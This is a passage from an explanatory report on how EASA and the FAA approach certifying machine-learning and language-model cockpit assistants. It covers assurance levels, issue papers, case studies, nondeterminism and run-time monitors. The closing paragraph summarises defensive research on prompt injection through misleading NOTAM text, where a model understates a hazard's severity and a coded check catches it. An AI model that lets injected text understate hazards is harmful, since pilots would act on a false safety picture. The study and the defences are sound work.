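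EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of items inside an AI/ML constituent. In conventional systems, a maker can sometimes develop one component less strictly because another, independent component backs it up. If the run-time monitor from the ceiling example were part of the constituent, the maker could not use it to justify a lower assurance level for the model. The monitor would still keep some wrong ceilings from reaching the pilot. Issue 02 has separate objectives for mitigating the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain a model.

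### What the pilot needs to see

EASA splits explainability according to who needs the explanation. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need details of the model's inner workings to find its limits and the causes of its errors. Pilots need relevant information they can understand in time to use it. For example, an assistant might mark doubtful words in a transcript and offer a button to replay the audio, or show the original cloud group beside its sentence about the ceiling.

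Issue 02 also covers how people and systems communicate, how the design handles errors, and what happens when the system fails. One of its first objectives is for the applicant to identify every kind of user and their likely expertise. This could be difficult for a company selling to flying schools, because an experienced instructor would notice a transcript with an absurd altitude clearance, but a student on a third lesson might not. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes de-skilling and competency gaps among the agency's ethics objectives. A student who has only read plain-English summaries may be unable to check one against the METAR, and the case for a less severe failure grade depended on the pilot making that check.

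### After release

The conditions in which a frozen model operates change during service. Aviation data are updated every 28 days, so a transcriber will soon have to transcribe waypoint names that were not in its training recordings. New headsets or a new controller's accent could also take it outside its ODD. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect such drift in the data, as well as declining performance, misuse and unexpected behaviour.

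Issue 02 calls for recording data to monitor safety continuously and to support accident investigations. Airlines have staff who routinely analyse flight data, but the owner of a four-seat aeroplane doesn't, so the maker would have to build the recording and reporting into the product. The maker would also have to ask pilots for permission to collect radio recordings. After retraining the model to fix a problem, the maker has to make sure the fix hasn't caused errors elsewhere.

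### Which of these texts bind anyone

So far, none of EASA's AI texts is binding. Issue 02 describes itself as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA can still apply it to a particular project through a certification review item, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle how to handle a question the rules don't answer. An applicant today would use Issue 02 as the starting point for negotiation but could not be sure that meeting its objectives was enough for approval.

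EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment in June, with comments due August 12. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge; and Level 3 systems. According to the essay quoted earlier, it would also allow off-the-shelf models, including large language models, within strict limits on criticality.

The essay also describes a change that would let EASA lower a system's required assurance level by one step if its maker shows that it makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This partly answers the complaint that regulators compare an assistant with perfection rather than with a tired pilot. But the maker would need good evidence of the benefit, and no maker of a general aviation assistant has published any.

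EASA's formal rulemaking is separate. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, with means of compliance and guidance. Ryan reports that comments closed in March 2026. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules final decisions on this material for 2027. The second proposal was due for consultation in 2026 but had not appeared by September.

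| Text | Date | Status | What an applicant can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | Published guidance, not binding | Use it as the starting point for talks with EASA |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft; comments closed in August | See where EASA is heading, including on Level 3 |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026; decision planned for 2027 | Prepare for the likely general requirements |
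| Second proposal, for individual domains | Planned for 2026 | Still to come in September 2026 | Nothing yet |

The second proposal could affect private pilots and flying schools. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, includes the regulations on air operations and aircrew among those to be amended. These regulations contain the European rules on tablets and pilot licences. EASA might leave simple apps alone, as it does under the current tablet rules, but the rulemaking allows it to set AI requirements for apps that have never needed approval.

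### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, has been in force since August 2024. It sets requirements for high-risk systems, covering matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, but most of them do not apply directly to aviation products. Instead, Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission adopts aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components (as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139*). The requirements will therefore apply to the maker of an assistant only through those rules.

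The EU revised this arrangement in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which extends the duty to seven more articles of the basic aviation law. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* notes that the regulation leaves aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures in place, so EASA would remain the body that certifies a cockpit assistant.

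Article 108 has applied since July 27, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*. IntuitionLabs reports that the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. That date matters less for aviation, where the practical date is whenever the aviation rules take effect. EASA plans to finish its general specifications in 2027.

The Omnibus also clarified what a safety component is. According to the law firm Steptoe, its intended purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and AI used only for things like user assistance or convenience doesn't count. By this test, a ceiling alarm is probably a safety component, but a transcriber sold as a convenience might not be, even though it could cause the same accident if it got an altitude wrong. This could tempt makers to understate what their products do. That may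 not help them much with EASA, whose framework is wider, since Issue 02 covers systems that support tasks performed by aircrew.

### The industry standard

EASA and the FAA usually leave detailed methods to industry standards such as DO-178C. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics standards, and SAE International, an engineering society, has been developing the equivalent for machine learning since 2019. It will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

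ED-324 has not been published yet. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026, and the working group next meets on December 7. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

The August 2025 draft covered only frozen models trained by supervised learning, in functions up to DAL C. A maker would still start with a functional hazard assessment, and could not use the standard if it called for a DAL above C. The committee set these limits to keep the risk low while the methods are new, and plans to cover reinforcement learning and other techniques in a later issue.

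The draft leaves out human factors and information security, which the committee is covering in separate reports, also still in draft. Handling human factors separately may be reasonable for a traffic detector that feeds an alarm. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to be for runway overrun warnings and then traffic detection, both fairly narrow jobs. A text assistant is harder to evaluate apart from its reader. A maker could follow every step of the draft and produce an excellent transcriber without finding out whether a busy pilot reads "two thousand" on the screen and forgets that the controller said "three".

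## How the FAA handles machine learning project by project

A US applicant can start certifying a trained model without waiting for the ED-324 standard. The FAA works out the required evidence with each company separately and writes the result into an issue paper, its record of how to settle a new or unusual question in one certification project. Outsiders rarely see what the FAA accepted. The public record consists mainly of a 2024 roadmap and companies' accounts of their own projects.

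### The 2024 roadmap

In 2022 the FAA's research advisory committee recommended that the agency start work on AI assurance. The FAA then hired a chief adviser on machine learning that June, began planning a roadmap in January 2023, and released it in the summer of 2024 after two rounds of discussion with industry, according to its slides for the committee (FAA, 2024).

The FAA built the roadmap on seven principles. Existing aviation rules and methods apply to AI unless they prove inadequate. The agency focuses on safety and considers wider social questions only when they affect it, as they would if a pilot-health monitor worked worse for some ethnic groups. Designers should treat AI as a computer, not a person. Systems that are fixed ("learned") and systems that keep adapting ("learning") need separate methods. The FAA will introduce AI in steps, gain experience where the risk is lowest,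 and use industry standards as committees finish them.

Because the FAA is keeping its existing rules, if pilots misread a transcript or stop checking the METAR, it would treat this as an ordinary human factors problem under its current guidance on automation, unless AI adds a risk that other automation lacks. A fluent but false sentence might be such a risk, since older displays don't compose sentences.

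The distinction between learned and learning AI matters most after release. The designer of a learned system may retrain it on data collected in service but must assure each new version, which limits how often updates can go out. The FAA thinks it may need new regulations for systems that keep learning in the air, perhaps with repeated certification. It expected research on these systems to take more than three years from 2024. It thought regulators might agree on common methods for highly critical learned systems in three to five years.

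Under the incremental approach, companies propose low-risk projects and the FAA writes criteria for each. Once several projects have raised the same questions, the FAA can turn its answers into a position paper on that use, and eventually into an advisory circular. The FAA planned to study three uses: a network that replaces equations too slow to solve in flight, one that recognizes features in an image, and one that perceives the aircraft's surroundings. None of these generates text, so a generative cockpit assistant would be a use the FAA had not planned to study. The roadmap does discuss large language models, but as tools for engineers, for example to generate software tests or review compliance reports.

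### What has followed since

The FAA promised two drafts by the end of 2024. One, a policy statement, would tell applicants to disclose any use of AI, either in their systems or in preparing their documents, and to discuss a certification path early. The other, a memo, would list starting points for the FAA and the applicant. Position papers were due in early 2026, and advisory circulars had no due date.

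The FAA does not appear to have issued any general policy on machine learning. On September 28, 2026, its page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, and its page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment* listed three, on manufacturers' compliance systems, amateur-built aircraft and experimental certificates. These pages cover only documents open for comment, so they wouldn't show a memo that the FAA circulated internally. In August, the FAA did publish draft guidance on cockpit controls, including voice commands, according to *FAA Updates Cockpit-Control Guidance for Touchscreens, Voice Commands* (Ryan, 2026).

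The FAA has continued to hold its technical exchange meetings so that companies, researchers and other regulators can compare methods without committing themselves. In a NASA talk at the March 2024 meeting, *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, Neogi (2024) asked what evidence would be sufficient to show that a machine learning component meets its requirements. She argued that without an answer, development costs too much and nobody can manage the risks. The FAA acknowledges in *Technical Discipline*, the page on its chief adviser's work, that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

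Congress may push the FAA to turn its project-by-project decisions into general policy faster. A bill with support from both parties would require the agency to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*). The FAA would also have to publish standard timelines and criteria for turning recurring issue papers into stable policy (Congress.wiki, *Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act*). A House panel advanced the bill in September (Ryan, 2026, *House Panel Advances AAM Certification Bill*). The bill is mainly about electric air taxis, but stable policy would also help a small avionics company that cannot afford to negotiate everything from scratch.

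### How an issue paper works

The FAA describes the process in an advisory circular from 2014. For a machine learning project it runs roughly as follows:

1. The company tells the FAA that its design contains machine learning, preferably before it has built much.
2. It submits a white paper describing the model, the intended function, the training data and the tests so far.
3. The FAA drafts the issue paper, stating the question, the background and the evidence it would accept.
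4. The company responds by agreeing or proposing something else, and the two sides may go back and forth several times.
5. When they agree, the FAA closes the paper with a conclusion that fixes the means of compliance.
6. The company produces the evidence, and the FAA checks it against the paper.

If the existing regulations do not cover a hazard, the FAA can also write special conditions, which are extra requirements for that one design. It publishes these, so later applicants can read them, while issue papers usually stay between the FAA and the applicant.

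A closed issue paper approves a way of showing compliance, but the company must still show that its product complies. A company may test before the paper closes, but it risks having to repeat the work if the FAA wants different evidence. The company and the FAA therefore need to agree on the intended function, the failure grade, the operational design domain, and numerical requirements for the model before serious testing.

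At its exchange meetings, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model for those requirements. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer for the 2025 European Rotorcraft Forum, lists them. The table applies each to a network that recommends a cruising altitude.

| Characteristic | What the applicant would have to settle |
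|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the network must match the correct altitudes in its data |
| Behaviour | What it does with normal inputs, and with inputs outside its stated range, such as an impossible weight |
| Expected error | How large its errors will be on flights that were not in the data |
| Level of confidence | How sure the statistics make that error figure, for example 95% |
| Sensitivity | How far the recommended altitude may move when the weight changes by 50 pounds |
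| Data completeness | Whether the data cover every valid combination of weight, temperature and other inputs |

A company that chose these limits after testing could pick ones its model already met. Agreeing on them before testing prevents this and protects the company from an FAA specialist who asks for more at the end.

### Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude function

The best documented success under this process is Recommended Cruise Level, a function from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computing, so Collins used a compact neural network.

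Kyle Ford of Collins said at a 2025 business aviation convention that the function "wasn't a new capability" and that Collins chose it to test the certification path (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The pilot decides whether to follow the function's advice, so a bad recommendation would have little effect, and Collins and the FAA could classify the function as DAL D.

Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year. Its white paper described the network and its operational design domain, the origin and selection of the training data, the training procedure and tools, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA agreed in an approved issue paper that evidence of this kind could satisfy its rules. Collins can use the method under several technical standard orders, so it should not have to negotiate again for each piece of equipment. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the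 network had to meet the usual assurance requirements even though it was only a small part of the software.

The case is encouraging but was about as easy as a machine learning case can be. At DAL D, Collins could largely avoid tracing individual weights to detailed requirements. It also had the conventional algorithm to supply correct answers, a source that doesn't exist for NOTAM summaries. If the conventional algorithm had four inputs with 100 values each and needed a hundredth of a second per combination, one processor could calculate all 100 million answers in under two weeks.

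The accounts also come from Collins, where Ford works, as does Cofer, one of the three authors. Neither account includes the accuracy the FAA required or the number of tests.

### Daedalean's landing guidance

From September 2020 to September 2021, the FAA and Daedalean, a Swiss company, jointly researched landing guidance for private aeroplanes, with the landing assistant as a possible backup when GPS fails. Nobody applied for approval as part of the project. The FAA wanted to learn whether Europe's W-shaped process could satisfy the FAA's certification aims, and to inform future requirements for optional safety equipment that can take the lighter approval route.

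*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system whose only external sensor is a forward-looking camera. It works by day, in good visibility, on hard runways. One neural network, with tracking software, finds runways in the image. After a runway is selected by the pilot or from the flight plan, a second network estimates its geometry from a cropped image. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position relative to the runway, smooths the results over time, and shows how far the aircraft is from the correct descent path. A separate detector checks whether each image resembles those the networks can handle.

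Dividing the work this way leaves less to take on trust. The networks only interpret the image, and engineers can use conventional methods to check the geometry that turns a runway's outline into a position.

The team flew an experimental Cessna 182 in Florida in March 2021, with FAA researchers present. The executive summary lists two flights and 18 approaches, but the appendix has plots for 20. Some were standard landings, and others tested the system in difficult conditions. In one set of images, the runway looked darker than it did to the pilots because the camera had a fixed aperture and a limit on exposure time.

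Balduzzi and colleagues measured several kinds of error separately:

- how far the second network's estimates were from the true runway geometry, and how such errors affect the calculated distance, altitude and descent path
- how often the detector let through unsuitable images or rejected good ones
- the chance of failing to detect a runway, and how long the system kept tracking one before losing it
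- how long an error lasted from one image to the next

Consecutive images from an approach are nearly identical, so an error can persist across many of them. If errors last about two seconds, a one-minute approach recorded at ten images a second yields 600 images but only about 30 independent readings. Counting all 10,800 images from eighteen such approaches as separate tests would overstate the evidence about twentyfold. The same caution applies to testing a transcriber on long recordings of one controller.

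The team concluded that the system performed well and that they understood the cases where it failed. In a release carried by AVweb (2022), Daedalean said that the system had identified runways it had never seen in training as well as familiar ones. But even 18 perfect approaches would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails on fewer than about 15% of approaches. The hazard analysis was limited in scope, and the FAA states at the front of the report that the document is not agency policy. The project is better evidence that a small company can follow the W-shaped process than that its product is safe enough to install.

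### PilotEye and other small-aircraft projects

Daedalean's commercial test case is PilotEye, which uses a camera to detect other aircraft, including gliders that don't broadcast their position. Its partner Avidyne, a US avionics maker, applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate in December 2021, with EASA validating the work at the same time, according to Daedalean's account in Future Transport-News, *Behind the Scenes*. Warwick reports in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean later expected approval by the end of 2024 or early 2025.

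That date passed. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported in 2025 that the project had passed two of the four software audits, with the third starting that summer. The audits cover the plans, development, testing and final product, in that order. According to AOPA, no regulator had yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation.

PilotEye has taken far longer than the Collins function, probably because its job is harder. No existing algorithm gives the right answer for every picture of the sky, and a pilot who relies on the system could be hurt if it misses a glider. PilotEye is also a first case for both the FAA and EASA, and Daedalean's chief executive told AOPA that the two regulators were watching each other's progress to stay aligned. Destinus, a maker of unmanned aircraft, announced in August 2025 that it would acquire Daedalean and use the technology in its own civil and defence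 systems, which adds some uncertainty for private pilots.

At the convention where Ford spoke, Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which makes electric air taxis, said that only three functions in its autonomous flight software depend on machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. One test aircraft stopped by itself for an unexpected object on a taxiway. Jon Damush, who runs the avionics company uAvionix, also spoke there and described a machine-learning detection system whose developers flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train it. Neither reported an FAA approval for these functions.

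Like Daedalean, these companies give machine learning a few narrow tasks and surround it with conventional software. Durand described layers that detect when a model has failed, alert the pilot and switch to a safe mode. He also asked how a company could periodically update a trained model without full recertification, a question the FAA has not settled.

### What the FAA's own research says

In June 2026 the US government published an FAA-sponsored study, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*. The researchers reviewed methods for checking trained models and for limiting the damage when a model is wrong. They concluded that AI systems need significant advances in assurance and certification, including better ways to handle a model's uncertainty, before they can safely do safety-critical work. They recommended new AI-specific standards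 and certification processes, and more research on how people work with AI and on monitoring it in flight.

This can be consistent with the FAA's expectation that its existing rules are adequate for learned AI, despite the apparent conflict, because the study is about the means of compliance, not the rules themselves. The research ended in September 2024, so its conclusions leave out much of what regulators have since learned from PilotEye's audits.

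The study treats run-time assurance, in which a monitor limits what the AI can do, as one of the main ways to reduce risk. In its roadmap, the FAA asks why, if such a backup can guarantee correct behaviour, it should not be the main system. There may be no good reason in the case of the ceiling at Oshkosh, because conventional software that can catch a wrong ceiling can also display "overcast at 900 feet" by itself. A language model is more useful for condensing notices or answering unexpected questions, but for those tasks the monitor has no correct answer to compare with.

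A second FAA-sponsored project uses a different kind of argument, described in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026). It organizes the case for a system around three properties, which the FAA and NASA call overarching properties. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people need, correctness means that the system does what its specification requires, and innocuity means that anything extra it does is harmless. For a METAR summary, innocuity would rule out adding an unrequested "good conditions for landing". The FAA calls innocuity the hardest of the three to show for AI.

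That report's example, a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway, is at DAL A, two levels above the highest that EASA will initially accept. It is a worked argument and does not mean the FAA would approve such a system.

### Applications first or standards first

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the US approach as bottom-up, starting with applications, and the European one as top-down, starting with standards. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, so they have an interest in a single approval that US and European regulators both accept.

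The best argument for the FAA's approach is that real projects show which evidence companies can actually produce. EASA asked for mathematical bounds on generalisation before anyone could calculate useful ones for large networks. Collins and the FAA could skip that problem because the cruise-altitude function didn't require such bounds. Working project by project also keeps the effort in proportion to the risk and lets the agency avoid writing general rules for technology that may soon change.

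Europe's approach is more open and predictable. A startup can read EASA's objectives before it spends any money, and two similar products should get similar treatment. Under the FAA's approach, a company often cannot learn what its competitors agreed to, and the early lessons go to firms that can afford them. Collins could spend a year on a function that added nothing new, but the maker of a $10-a-month weather app probably couldn't. The FAA admits in the roadmap that uncertainty about acceptable methods keeps products off the market.

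The approaches overlap in practice. EASA also settles individual projects through its own review papers, and both agencies are starting with frozen models in less critical functions. They disagree more about what counts as good evidence. The FAA is concerned that the draft ED-324 standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model, while EASA's learning assurance rests largely on records of that process.

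Which side is right probably depends on how completely anyone can test the finished model. For a cruise-altitude network with a few inputs, development records add little once the model has been thoroughly tested. Nobody can test a radio transcriber on every accent, headset and garbled call, so how its makers gathered its training recordings matters much more. So EASA has the stronger argument for assistants that work with language.

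An applicant that wants both FAA and EASA approval has to meet both agencies' requirements. The rotorcraft paper gives no cost figures but warns that duplicated work could make machine learning uneconomic. Much of the testing could count toward both approvals. Records are a bigger risk, because a company that began with the FAA alone and kept poor notes on where its recordings came from might have to collect them again for EASA. Bezzecchi and colleagues advise building components to meet the stricter agency's standard on each requirement. They also want the agencies to accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement and to run joint pilot projects.

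The cost of a second approval could determine whether a general aviation product gets built. If that approval cost $1 million, a company selling 500 units would have to charge $2,000 more for each, while pilots could instead use an app on a tablet they already own. A small company would probably seek approval on only one continent, and pilots on the other would keep using the app.

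## Where generative models fall short of the development evidence

No regulator has published an agreed way to approve a cockpit assistant built on a large language model. The trained functions that have got furthest, such as Collins's cruise-altitude network, produce a number or pick out an object in an image. The maker of an assistant that writes sentences has to work out which of the European texts apply to its product and how much of the required evidence it could supply.

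### Which texts cover language models

EASA's first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, does not cover generative models. It covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. In an announcement reprinted by Avionics and Testing Innovations as *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, EASA says it will later extend the framework to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based technologies, and hybrid and generative systems, but gives no date.

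The draft of ED-324/ARP6983 from SAE International and EUROCAE is for supervised models only, so it leaves them out too.

A maker could try to argue that its model fits these categories, since developers usually train a language model in stages and some of those stages do fit. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, without labels. Developers then train it on example answers, which is supervised learning. But most developers finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, and neither text covers it.

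Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper may go further. EASA's announcement of it doesn't mention language models, but the essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft explicitly covers generative language models. Both accounts can be right, because Waller's slides for EASA give language models as an example of hybrid AI, which mixes learned and knowledge-based techniques. However, the essay is an unofficial summary of the draft's opening chapters and doesn't explain how strict the limits on off-the-shelf models would be. A maker could raise the draft in talks with EASA but couldn't rely on it.

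American guidance has the same gap. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written for NASA to help the FAA and industry, lists the evidence that could support certification. It concentrates on fixed networks trained by supervised learning and leaves open how much evidence is enough. For now, the best way to judge a language model is to start with the evidence regulators ask for with ordinary trained models and see how much of it the maker could produce.

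### A function with limits

The maker of an Oshkosh assistant can state its intended function as "explains METARs and NOTAMs in plain English", but the underlying model will also answer questions about icing, a rough engine or taxes.

Developers usually restrict a chatbot with written instructions that accompany every question. The model follows them most of the time, but they are a weak limit for certification because they are just more input, and nobody can show that the model will always follow them.

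Conventional software can firmly limit what a pilot asks by replacing the text box with fixed choices. If the pilot can only choose an airport, a time and "explain the notices", they cannot ask about the engine. This closes the gap almost completely, but it also removes much of what pilots like about chatbots.

### A stated domain for free-form questions

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) provides a table format for writing an operational design domain because EASA gives developers no further guidance on writing one. A table suits a landing camera, whose inputs are easy to measure.

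EASA also wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. The radio transcriber had 1,920 boxes, and a domain defined by ten measurements, each split into five ranges, would have about 9.8 million.

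For typed questions, nobody has agreed on what to measure. "Is it legal to land at Oshkosh at four?" and "Is it safe to land at Oshkosh at four?" differ by one word and can have different answers. "Will I get in before the storms?" shares almost no words with either but is close in meaning to the second. A maker could define the domain by subject and add a filter that refuses everything else, but the filter would probably be another trained model with its own errors.

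Menus also help because a computer can list every possible request. With 5,000 airports, 24 arrival hours and ten standard questions, there are 1.2 million. The METAR in the answer also follows a code with known limits. The main text of a NOTAM doesn't, because the person who issues it can describe a hazard in many ways.

### Training data nobody can trace

EASA advises authorities to ask how an applicant selected, labelled and protected its data, because a model's behaviour depends on the data and the learning process. A company that rents a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can't give this information about the supplier's training text, because suppliers publish only general descriptions of it.

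A few developers, including the Allen Institute for AI, release their training data. An inspector could search it, and would presumably find forum posts that explain METARs correctly, others that get them wrong, and regulations that have since changed. Agogino and colleagues ask for data that are representative, relevant, complete and accurate. Publishing the data lets an inspector check for these qualities but doesn't ensure that the data have them.

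The maker can keep good records of the data it adds itself, such as aviation examples for further training and a separate test set. *Knots* (2025) is one such dataset, containing NOTAMs that experts have annotated for language models to parse.

The remaining gap is in the supplier's data, and closing it requires regulators to change what they accept. Proposed Issue 03 seems to move in that direction, since the essay mentions careful performance evaluation as a condition for using off-the-shelf models. It also describes "shadow operations", in which a system gathers real-world data, presumably before anyone acts on its output. A NOTAM summariser could do this cheaply by processing each day's notices on the ground for six months while experts check a sample.

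### Is non-determinism the obstacle?

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, which people often cite as a reason it can't be certified, but its maker can remove this variation.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each word or word fragment. At zero it picks the most likely one, so the same question should always produce the same answer.

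Answers from chat services can still vary at temperature zero. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can slightly change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a chat server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. The answer a pilot gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

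Such tiny differences matter only when two candidate words are almost tied, but a change in one word may change the rest of the answer. Longer answers vary more, according to research cited in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that when the temperature is above zero, these numerical effects are negligible for words with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

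Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, rewrote the calculations so that the way requests were grouped didn't affect the output. They got 1,000 identical outputs from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 61.5% from this method. It also describes a faster one, LLM-42, which checks the output and redoes the work only where necessary. Even *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic inference, accepts that identical output is achievable. On a tablet or panel computer that handles one request at a time, other customers' requests can't interfere.

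With a repeatable model, investigators can replay what a pilot saw, and a maker can compare two versions exactly. But a repeatable model can still be unpredictable. The seven-number network in the earlier example was perfectly repeatable after rounding, and it missed a 900-foot ceiling every time.

Suppose a maker has tested a frozen model on the notice "RWY 18/36 CLSD DLY 1800-2300", which means that the runway closes daily between those hours. The maker knows exactly what the model will write for that notice, but not whether it will keep the Saturday exception in "RWY 18/36 CLSD 1800-2300 DLY EXC SAT". With conventional code, an engineer can read the rule for schedules and work out what happens to a notice nobody has tried. A language model has no such rule to read, even at temperature zero.

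Random output is not a major problem for testing, because the 3/*n* calculation still works if the test questions resemble those in service. Repeatability can also hide a model's uncertainty. If a model gives the wrong hours for a notice 60% of the time, asking it ten times will probably expose the problem. At temperature zero, the same model would probably give the wrong hours every time, with no variation to reveal its uncertainty.

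### Explanations that match the computation

EASA wants explanations that a pilot can use in time, and more detailed ones for engineers and investigators. If the Oshkosh pilot asks a chatbot why it advised against landing at four, it will give a reason, perhaps the overcast at 900 feet. But it generates that reason like any other text, so the reason need not match the calculation that produced the advice. The forecast thunderstorms might have mattered more, or the model might tend towards caution.

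Some developers already promise more traceable reasoning. Ryan reports that Kairós Aeroespacial, a finalist in a competition at EASA's September conference, says its FOR-DEC AI is meant to let the crew trace its reasoning as they compare options.

A maker could test such a claim by changing one input at a time. If the explanation cites the ceiling, raising it from 900 to 9,000 feet should usually change the advice, but reordering the notices shouldn't. Software could run thousands of these comparisons overnight. Good results would show that the explanations fit the model's behaviour in the cases tested, but they wouldn't show how the model calculated its advice.

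The original METAR beside the generated sentence is probably more useful to the pilot than the explanation. The largest gap is for engineers, who still can't trace a wrong answer to its cause.

### Verification against requirements

EASA's objectives call for evidence of generalisation and robustness, and for verification against a formal specification. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical tests alone can't meet these objectives, because no finite set of tests covers a very large range of inputs.

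Mathematical proof is the alternative. The program Reluplex proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Those networks are small and take a few numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so an engineer can write down a condition and use the program to check whether any input violates it.

Language models are much too large for that kind of proof, and even if they weren't, a proof would need a precise requirement. "The summary shall include every notice that matters to this flight" is a reasonable aim but too vague to prove, because which notices matter depends on the pilot and the aircraft. A closed taxiway may not affect most flights, but it matters to a pilot who needs fuel if it is the only route to the pump.

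Narrower requirements work better. For example, a maker can require every sentence about a closed runway to name the runway and give the closure hours in local time, then count failures. This approach fits the draft ED-324, whose committee treats a trained model's safety as largely a matter of meeting performance thresholds with an accepted error rate. The applicant and regulator would still have to agree on the threshold and on who decides whether a summary is right.

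### When the supplier changes the model

EASA wants configuration control for AI systems, as for other avionics, and warns that model updates can affect how these systems behave. With a cloud assistant, the supplier may replace the model, edit the hidden instructions, change how the service finds data or move it to different hardware. The company that sells the assistant to pilots may not hear about all of these changes.

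Some suppliers let business customers choose a dated version, which fixes the weights but not all the software around them. Suppliers also retire old versions, often within a few years, whereas a panel-mounted radio can stay in a Cessna for thirty. A maker of installed equipment would need either a very unusual contract or its own copy of the weights.

Repeatability makes updates much easier to check. Suppose the maker runs the old and new versions on 100,000 archived notices and 2% of the summaries differ. People then have to read only those 2,000 pairs, which they need to do because an average score can hide new mistakes. A version that corrects 50 old errors and adds 20 new ones scores better, but one of the 20 might involve a runway closure that the old version handled correctly.

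### Ways to bound the model

Most proposed remedies limit what the model can do or what the pilot sees. Each leaves something for the maker to measure.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Evidence it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Output made only of quoted source text | Invented facts, since a program can match each quotation to the original | How often the model omits a notice, or quotes a closure without its hours |
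| Retrieval from official data | Answers from outdated training data | How often the system fetches the right report and states it correctly |
| Fixed answer format | Missing fields and unrequested advice | Whether the contents of the fields are right |
| Run-time monitor | Errors the monitor can recognise | What share of real errors it recognises, and how often it blocks good answers |
| Frozen weights on the device | Unannounced changes and lost connections | Accuracy of the smaller model on that hardware |
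| Only functions with minor failure effects | Serious harm from a wrong answer | A hazard assessment showing that misleading output, as well as no output, is minor |

Researchers have tried several of these techniques in aviation. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) applies retrieval to drone rules. Retrieval suits that job better than it suits a pilot in flight, because rules change slowly and someone preparing an application has time to open the cited paragraph. *NOTAM-Evolve* (2025) uses aviation knowledge to guide a language model's interpretation of NOTAMs.

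*Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026), a study of misleading text in NOTAMs, combines a fixed output format with a conventional check. The model has to return a green, yellow or red safety level, a list of restrictions, a list of anomalies and a summary. NOTAMs in the international format carry a coded line, the Q line, which classifies the notice. The researchers use this code to set a minimum severity, and count the model's verdict as understated if it falls below that. The check is useful because the code comes from the office that issued the notice and doesn't depend on the model's reading of the text. It can't catch an understated verdict if the office chose the wrong code, or if the text mentions a hazard that the code doesn't cover.

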